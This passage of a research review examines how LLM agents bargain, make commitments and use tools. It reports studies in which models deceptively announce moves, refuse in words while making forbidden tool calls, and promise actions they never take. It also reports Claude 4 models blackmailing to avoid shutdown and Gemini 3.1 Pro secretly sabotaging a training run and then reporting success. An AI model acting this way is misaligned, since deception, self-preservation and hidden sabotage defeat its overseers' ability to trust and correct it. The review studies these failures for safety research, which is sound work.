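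When Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other, both started by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, both were announcing their orders truthfully. Each could see after every round that the other had announced falsely, so lying had become pointless. A buyer's agent facing a hidden script can't check messages this way and might believe friendly ones for longer.

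Shi and colleagues warn against using these rates to estimate how often deployed systems deceive. Claude's rate alone ranged from 0% to 62% depending on the game, so any single figure would be misleading.

### Messages that make play steadier

Non-binding messages can change how models play. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for ten rounds. Without messages, players changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. This fell to 18.9% when they could send a one-sentence message before each round. Across 96 combinations of model, game and background story, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five. Average payoffs also rose, because players settled more often on the cooperative outcome.

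Much of the improvement came from players no longer switching moves after every round, as 91.5% of those based on a version of Qwen did without messages. Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from Qwen's games with irrelevant text in place of the partner's message. The irrelevant text had more than half the immediate effect of the real message, so some of the stability did not depend on what the partner had promised.

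The finding is consistent with the evidence on broken announcements, because a model can play steadily and still be dishonest about its moves. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish in every round but nearly always announced the cheap one. Its play would still count as perfectly stable by this measure.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5, in a game where two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends at the first attack. Without messages, 65% of games ended in an attack, compared with 42.5% when the agents could send public messages.

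But almost all the attacks came in the first period, before either agent could have read a message, so the content of the messages can't explain much of the difference. The agents may have been more patient because they knew they would be able to talk, or they may have reacted to the change in the prompt. When Chupilkin told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack, which fits GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines in Payne's crises.

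### Moves that last only one turn

Models in these experiments could break their word but had no way to bind themselves, because each action covered a single turn or round and the model was then free to choose again. Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 62% to 85% of games, depending on the model, but a model could make its threats credible only by building a record of carrying them out. The experiments support the claim that models can state mild intentions and then act harshly. They give no evidence that a model would start a subagent or install a script to take the harsh action, because none of the games offered that option.

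Some of the experiments described earlier did offer a lasting commitment device, but not one that could contradict a friendly message. The sellers in Hillenbrand and colleagues' pricing game couldn't talk to each other, and the mediator in Tewolde and colleagues' games had a public plan, so delegating to it could not mislead anyone about how it would play.

The crises and games also differ from deployed systems because the model named its move in a written answer, much as it wrote its announcement, while a deployed agent usually acts through tool calls. A model that has learned to show restraint in writing may not show the same restraint when it uses tools.

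## Refusing in words while acting through tools

Developers have taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly by rewarding what the models write. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models that refuse in words also hold back their tool calls. All six models sometimes refused a request in words while making the requested tool call.

### Refusals that came with the forbidden call

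The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, all of which now have successors. Cartagena and Teixeira gave them simulated jobs in six regulated fields, such as finance, law and drug research, each with four or five mock tools. The harmful requests asked for protected data, and the tools returned invented personal records. They ran each request under three versions of the model's standing instructions: one neutral, one telling the model to check that every action was authorised, and one encouraging it to use tools.

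Fixed rules determined whether the model had attempted a forbidden call, and a separate search for phrases such as "I cannot" determined whether its final message was a refusal. A run counts as a "GAP" case if the model attempts a forbidden call, then refuses in its final message without revealing any of the personal records.

When the instructions stressed safety, models refused in words but still made forbidden calls in 219 runs, about 5% of those with harmful requests. Of these, 167 involved one forbidden call and the rest involved two. Under the same instructions, the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused.

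Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because the final message comes after the tool calls, and the decision to refuse may have come only after them too. A model could break the rules by looking up patient records, then decline to pass them on after seeing what they contained.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) a harmful request, a web address and a tool for fetching the page. When a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. Fetching a page does little harm in itself, so this result is better evidence of a mismatch between the models' words and actions than of danger.

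Claude's low rate in the GAP tests also needs careful interpretation, because Claude often made no tool calls. Under neutral instructions, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no tool call in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. In one run, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it and resolved not to go along, but then tried to read four secret passwords and keys. It reasoned that the tools' access controls would block the request if the user lacked permission. The programmer agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams similarly left problems for each other to handle.

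Cartagena and Teixeira also tested runtime rules, using separate software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned while the agent worked. Under neutral instructions, the rules reduced the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the model's text by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. They had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls. But the test could hardly have detected deterrence, because a model learned about the rules only when they blocked a call, and that call already counted as an attempt.

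### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared how models handle harmful requests in chat and with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in sets of three: one in plain chat, one with tools, and one with tools and more pressure on the model. Half of the sets were harmful, so each of the five open-weight models faced 384 harmful sets. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe tool calls, such as those that left out a required authorisation.

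| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call with tools | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its tool calls. Qwen3 and Command R refused at similar rates in chat, but Qwen3's gap between refusing in words and acting through tools was about five times as large. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its small gap doesn't show good judgement.

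The refusals and the unsafe calls in this study come from separate runs. The study therefore shows that restraint in chat doesn't predict restraint with tools, not that a model refuses and acts at the same time. The prompts with tools also named specific tools, so some of the difference in behavior may come from the change in wording.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless chat prompts, then measured how strongly each new prompt showed that difference. They treated this measure as a refusal signal because earlier research had linked similar measures to refusal.

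In four of the five models, the signal just before the model answered or acted was weaker when the model had tools. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. When one safe run and one unsafe run were picked at random, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

But the weaker signal explains only part of the gap. When Gupta and colleagues restored it to its level in chat, this eliminated between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models stopped calling tools altogether. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls tools much more than which calls it makes.

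### Why restraint learned in chat may not carry over

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the first. In some of their runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of sensitive details in its message but put the real details into its tool calls. Evidence from inside the models only partly supports this idea. In three of the five models Gupta and colleagues studied, a similar signal was present with and without tools but was weaker with them, which suggests a single process that tools interfere with.

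The format of the tool descriptions may cause some of the interference. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. Agents usually receive tool descriptions in a structured format designed for software. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as plain text, the activations of three models again separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well as in chat. Replacing the words in the structured descriptions with nonsense made little difference. They tentatively suggest that models have learned to associate the format with taking action. When they had four models judge each request using the plain descriptions before acting on it, the average refusal rate rose from 24% to 71%.

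An agent may also lack an obvious way to refuse. According to *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused the harmful tasks in a standard test when they ran as plain tool-calling agents. They refused more than 90% of these tasks when given a step for thinking about safety and a tool for refusing. Neither model had any extra training, so both could already recognise most of the harmful tasks.

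In other cases, safety training had barely covered tool use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. This had been enough for models that people used mostly for chat, but in simulated workplaces where they had tools, the Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. A November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing the task as intended, also found that chat-style safety training did not eliminate misbehaviour in agentic tasks.

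Kutasov and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to train on agentic examples. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations like those in the test, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of these brought it to about 1%.

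Training on a much smaller set of ordinary chats worked equally well. In these chats, the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas and used no tools. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment than the models trained on situations like those in the test. Adding tool descriptions to other chat training produced a small further improvement, even though the tools were useless for the task. Chat training can therefore carry over to tool use, at least when it teaches reasons and covers varied settings.

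Nawal and colleagues also saw some transfer from written refusals to tool calls. They trained each of their seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still made nearly all the harmless calls. The other four made fewer harmless calls or produced broken output. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is hard to say why only some models benefited.

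*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes newer methods that train on whole sequences of tool use. One combines refusals of harmful tasks with multi-step examples of harmless ones, and another teaches agents to ask the user before taking sensitive actions. These methods have begun to make agents safer without making them less useful. However, most of this work covers agents with clearly defined tools rather than those that operate a computer through its screen.

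### Promises with no tool call behind them

A model can also promise an action and never take it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that say things like "I'll remind you tomorrow" when they have no way to do so. Many assistants run only when the user writes to them, so no reminder will come unless the assistant schedules one.

Tang and colleagues collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and memory between conversations. They tested these in five set-ups. The assistant had no tools in the first and basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator, in the second. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory store or a way to pass tasks to human staff. A reply failed if it made a promise the assistant couldn't keep, claimed an action it hadn't taken, or made a feasible promise without the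 tool call needed to carry it out.

With no tools and no information about their limits, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made impossible promises in 37.2% and false claims in 8.7%, such as saying that a reminder was already set. The failure rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was only 4.4%, mostly because it told users what it couldn't do.

GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. It labeled more replies as failures than human annotators did, but even after a generous correction for this, the small models' failure rate was at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on the choice of requests, more than half of which Tang and colleagues wrote from templates. The small models failed about twice as often on these as on requests taken from real voice-assistant commands.

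Giving the small models a scheduler reduced their failure rate to 14.8%, but they still failed to make the tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. GPT-6.1 Sol failed to do so for 1.2%.

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes and also counted needless refusals, in which an assistant declined something it could have done. The table shows the changes for the small models in percentage points.

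| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can do between messages | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to call the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

With no tools, the assistant couldn't fulfil any of the requests, so none of its refusals were needless. Checking and rewriting replies gave the best results, though it raised needless refusals by 5.0 points when the assistant had a memory store. It also made the assistant more honest but no more useful, because the rewrite removed the promise without adding the missing tool call.

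The small models seem to have failed in these ways because they lacked information about their limits, not as a strategy. They gained nothing from the failures and often stopped once they had that information. In a negotiation, though, an empty promise would look the same as a bluff. The table below shows, for the used-machine sale, how an agent's words can match or contradict its tool calls.

| | A tool call binds the seller's agent | No tool call binds it |
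|---|---|---|
| **Binding words:** "I can't go below $460" | An open commitment, because the agent has installed the script and says so | An empty commitment, because there is no script. The nearest evidence is the reminders that assistants promised but never scheduled. |
| **Conciliatory words:** "happy to keep talking" | A hidden commitment, because the agent has installed the script and doesn't mention it. The nearest evidence is the refusals that came with a forbidden call. | Ordinary bargaining, in which the agent can still lower its price |

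### From harmful requests to strategic commitments

The evidence fits the hidden commitment less well than it fits the other case. A harmful request gives a model a reason to refuse, but sellers normally want a minimum price. When Nawal and colleagues asked their models to summarise the same web pages for a harmless purpose, the models made the tool call 95% to 100% of the time. An agent that installs a price rule has no refusal to override, so a weakened refusal signal can't explain why it would install the rule while sending friendly messages.

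In the GAP tests, the model refused a user's request in words but carried it out for the same user through tool calls. In the sale, the agent writes to the buyer but installs the script for the seller, so each step may seem reasonable until someone compares them. Another difference is that most of the forbidden calls in the GAP tests looked up or exported data, which doesn't limit what the model can do next.

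The finding that a model's words are weak evidence of its tool calls does carry over. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave six older models a harmless instruction to open 50 files one at a time, without scripts or other agents, along with a tool that could process all the files in one call. Under the default wording, no model followed the instruction in any of 60 sessions. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction but used the shortcut. Nine people who read only the models' text could not tell in which sessions the models had followed the instruction.

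This resembles the pattern in the sale, because the models accepted a limit on delegation in words and then ignored it in their tool calls. But the behavior was easy to correct. When the prompt explicitly banned reading the files in a batch, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time. A single mid-session reminder worked in all 30 sessions in which Shin tried it. The models were probably taking a convenient shortcut, which does not work as a commitment.

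*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a more deliberate case. In a simulated AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Before the training run began, it planted a file that made the run skip the step it objected to. It then posted a summary reporting a successful run with no errors, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions about it. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs of the simulation and openly in another eight. Eleven other models interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs in total, although most of them sometimes interfered openly.

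As in the sale, Gemini's tool call fixed a later outcome and its message hid this, but Gemini acted to stop the experiment rather than to change how someone else would respond. Lynch and colleagues were also looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario partly to Gemini, whose output in 12 of the 20 runs mentioned that it might be in a test. This shows that a model can deliberately combine a hidden action with a reassuring message, but the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

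The two problems also need different remedies. A model that receives a harmful request should usually refuse it in both words and tool calls. A seller's agent with a legitimate minimum price has nothing to refuse, but it should avoid misleading the buyer, either by disclosing the minimum or by not suggesting that it might go lower. More refusal training wouldn't teach it this. Kutasov and colleagues' chats about ethical dilemmas might, because the reasons they explain could also apply to bargaining. However, the study's tests covered blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, not negotiation.

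## Tests and rules for commitments made through tools

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test how language models handle commitments when they bargain. Its research plan, by DiGiovanni, focuses on commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement. A model fails if it recommends such a commitment, even at a user's request, or if it doesn't suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help. It also fails if it misunderstands safe Pareto improvements after reading an explanation, or if it makes a high-stakes commitment without first using the time and tools it has to learn more.

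The tests would start in chat and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents. Later tests would use richer simulated worlds, such as the text adventures of MACHIAVELLI, which track a player's unethical acts, and Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The negotiations with subagents most resemble the used-machine sale, because a model could send the buyer a friendly message while giving its subagent a harsh instruction.

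The Center on Long-Term Risk published the plan in April 2026, and few results have appeared since. Its *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on first tests of models' willingness to make unwise commitments, and a benchmark still under construction. The update gives no failure rates and says that a staff shortage is holding the work back. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for the tests and a rough standard for what counts as unambiguously bad.

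DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and warns that training models to avoid them could have large harmful side effects. For example, models might learn to wait too long before making commitments that would support a safe improvement, such as adopting a surrogate goal.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test for such side effects. The researchers wanted models to respond to a harmless threat to burn money exactly as they would to an equally costly threat to hurt the user. They wrote 101 scenarios with both kinds of threat, versions with a pointless threat, and separate scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. Further training worked about as well as a procedure that translated the harmless threat into the ordinary one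 and had the model answer in a fresh conversation, and both did much better than a prompt. The translation procedure had the fewest side effects, while training and prompting changed some models' behaviour in situations where it should have stayed the same.

### The same sale with and without tools

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model bargains differently when it can bind itself than when it can only talk. The used-machine sale could serve as a test. In one version, the seller's agent can only send messages and make offers. In the other, it also has a code editor connected to the offer channel, a scheduler and the ability to start subagents. The user's instructions, the number of rounds and how the buyer bargains stay the same.

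In at least some runs, the seller has to benefit from binding itself. A permanent script that the buyer never sees earns the seller nothing extra in a simple sale, so a model that doesn't install one may just have worked that out. Researchers could let the seller show the buyer its script and give up access to it, which should raise the seller's share from $50 to $60. They could also give the buyer another offer that expires on Friday, so that the seller gains by hiding the script until Saturday.

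The researchers would then record four things about each run:

- **Locks made.** A lock is any script, scheduled job or subagent that would refuse a price the user would accept. The researchers can find locks by running copies of whatever the agent left in place against every price from $400 to $500.
- **Disclosure.** Did the buyer learn of the lock while it could still act on the information, and could it check?
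- **Reversibility.** In a copy of the run, the user tells the agent to cancel the lock, and the buyer then offers $450. This would expose locks that the agent can't remove, and also those it only says it has removed.
- **Match between messages and moves.** "Happy to keep talking" isn't false, so marking each statement as true or false would miss the problem. Instead, people who see only the messages could estimate the lowest price the seller will take. If they guess $445 and the script refuses everything below $460, the messages were misleading by $15.

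The agent might have installed the locks for convenience and forgotten them, so a high count would not show that it was being strategic. The researchers could distinguish strategy from convenience by telling the agent about one change to the sale at a time.

| Change to the sale | A strategic agent | A careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer can never see the script | Locks less often | Locks as often as before |
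| Offers come from a fixed list, whatever the seller does | Locks less often | Locks as often as before |
| A notice warns that the script is about to lose a sale the user would want | Tends to keep the script | Removes or edits the script |
| The agent can choose a script that it can edit or one that it can't, with equal effort | Prefers the one it can't edit | Has no clear preference |

Anthropic uses similar evidence to tell a model's mistake from a knowing choice. It looks at what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, and how its behaviour changed in nearby runs. It also reads the model's written reasoning, but cautiously, because the reasoning may not reflect how the model decided.

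The researchers also need to know how often the agent simply forgets. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) had assistants promise a colleague to do something, then had someone without the authority to cancel the promise try to cancel it. Llama 3.1 8B dropped the promise without asking in 61% of these runs, but also in 64% of runs in which nobody had tried to cancel it, so it was mostly forgetting rather than obeying. In the sale, the equivalent check is to measure how often an agent leaves a script running after a job that involves no bargaining.

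Suppose developers train a model only in dialogue to be open about its demands, and this cuts the share of sales with misleading messages from 40% to 10%. If the share with hidden locks in the version with tools also falls from 40% to about 10%, the restraint has carried over to tool use, but if it stays near 40%, the training has changed only the model's messages.

Two further checks would rule out a false success. The trained model should still be able to build a lock when its user openly asks for one, and it should still make open commitments that help both sides. If it fails either check, it may just have stopped using its tools, as Claude often did in the GAP tests. The researchers would also need many runs, because if a model hides a lock in one sale out of 50, it takes about 150 sales to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

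### Expiry dates and the right to cancel

A product could end every script and scheduled job after a set time unless the user renews it, much as Claude Code does with repeating prompts after seven days. This would stop forgotten processes like the ones Ash left running. It would also weaken deliberate locks, because the other side could wait for them to expire. Giving in to the script costs the buyer $10 compared with an even split, so if waiting costs $2 a day, the buyer will wait out any lock with less than five days left. A lock installed an hour before the buyer's deadline would still work, because the buyer couldn't wait for it to expire. Among useful commitments, the rule would most harm long ones, such as a promise to supply spare parts for two years.

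A right to cancel would deal with permanent locks, because a buyer who knows about the right can hold out for an even split. But it would also ruin many agreements that benefit both sides.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues studied agreements of this kind in a board game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). Two players cross a small grid and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter, but nearly all of each player's chips are a single colour. In one version, they can agree to supply the chips for each other's later moves, and nothing stops a player from breaking the agreement once it has what it needs.

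Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate binding contracts before they moved. For one type, a judge model wrote the terms as structured data, both players had to accept the result, and software transferred the chips automatically. For another, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the judge decided at each move whether the agreement covered it. The contracts could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did. A player who could cancel alone would have a reason to do so as soon as the other had paid for its moves. A right to cancel should therefore cover locks that one side made alone, but ending an agreement that both sides accepted should require both to agree.

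The rule must also settle who may cancel a commitment. Wei and colleagues argue that, regardless of rank, only the person who received a promise, or someone authorised by that person or the operator's policy, can release it. In the sale, only the seller's user should be able to remove the minimum price.

Current models often misjudge whether a promise still holds. In Wei and colleagues' simulated workplace, an assistant might promise to book a room for a colleague once the agenda was final. When that colleague cancelled the request directly, Qwen3.5 9B booked the room anyway in 69% of runs, sometimes after replying that it wouldn't. The larger Qwen3.8 27B never did this, but when a different colleague told it not to bother, it dropped the promise in 89% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%.

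When someone else reported that the first colleague had cancelled, each of the six models checked with that colleague in at most 44% of runs. A buyer might therefore get a price rule lifted by claiming that the seller's user had agreed to lift it.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise solved part of the problem. With the policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise without asking in 1% of runs after messages from people or bots without authority, down from 28%. But the policy did little to stop smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises, and GPT-6 Luna did this more often with the policy (49%) than without it (21%). These models had lost track of whether the promise still stood. Wei and colleagues also had five models keep a ledger of their promises, which eliminated the error in four of them. The ledger and the policy together raised GPT-6 Luna's share of fully correct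 responses to 83%, from 49% with the policy alone.

### Records, disclosure and a subagent's instructions

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller record for agents that delegate to each other. For each task, the record lists who asked whom for what, when the work starts, what counts as finished, the limits on permissions, budget and time, and the task's current state. Ending a task requires authority under the agreed terms, and its supporting tasks then close or lapse too. On reasoning, coding and tool-use tasks, teams using this system scored up to 18.7 points higher than teams organised in other ways.

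None of those tasks involved bargaining, but a similar record of the sale would show the user that a script was refusing every offer below $460. It would therefore prevent locks that the user doesn't know about. But it would also weaken commitments that depend on someone's ignorance. For instance, the threat in Gerratana and Koçkesen's bargaining example would fail if the outsider could read every offer in the record.

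Disclosing a script to the buyer would prevent sales from failing because the script was hidden. But it would also make permanent locks more profitable, much as the 2006 American disclosure rule seems to have made revenue-based pay for executives more attractive. Disclosure is therefore safer when combined with a right to cancel.

Full disclosure would also hurt sellers who use a script only to enforce a genuine minimum. A seller who had to reveal a minimum of $400 could expect an offer of $401. The disclosure rule could instead require the agent to say that a fixed script is answering offers, without giving the number. The buyer would then know not to treat a refusal as an opening position, although it couldn't tell how tough the script was.

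A parent agent could also instruct its subagents to show restraint, for example by asking before they let a sale fail. This would help when a subagent is rigid because it doesn't know that the user would take $450, but it wouldn't help with a script, which can't follow such instructions. It would also weaken any commitment that depends on a tough delegate, because a manager who has to consult the owner before overproducing is no more of a threat than the owner.

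Instructions alone may not be reliable enough either. Prompting was the weakest method in Oesterheld and colleagues' experiments, and it did not close the safety gap in the sepsis teams. A separate check on each refusal would probably work better than adding another instruction to the prompt.

### What the law says

The common law of agency, which governs people who act for others, generally forbids them to appoint subagents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes two exceptions. An agent may appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency, if it can't reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. The agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

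If courts applied these rules to AI, a user who switched on a product's subagents would arguably have consented to ordinary subagents, but perhaps not to one the user couldn't call back. But the rules were made for people and organisations, and a fixed script is neither. Kolt leaves open whether an AI subagent should have to report to the user as well as to the agent that created it, and doubts that agency law can settle all such questions.

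A separate issue is who is responsible for what an automated system does in a negotiation. In 2024, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a template for national laws on this, which takes effect only where a country enacts it. Under this template, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2025), a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the law attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected.

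The Model Law makes an exception for some unexpected actions. The buyer could not rely on a faulty script's sale of the machine for $46 if the seller could not reasonably have expected the sale and the buyer should have known that the seller didn't expect it. A seller can't disown a script's refusals just because software made them. But the Model Law does not itself require the seller to tell the buyer about the script, and leaves any such duty to other laws.

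Businesses could settle the matter by contract. *Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of May 2026. Two companies could list the automated systems that each may use, and each would guarantee that its systems' settings matched the contract. Under one option, a company that used an unlisted system would be bound by the system's actions and would have to compensate the other company for any resulting losses. If a seller's unlisted script kept a buyer waiting until a better offer expired, the seller might have to cover the buyer's loss.
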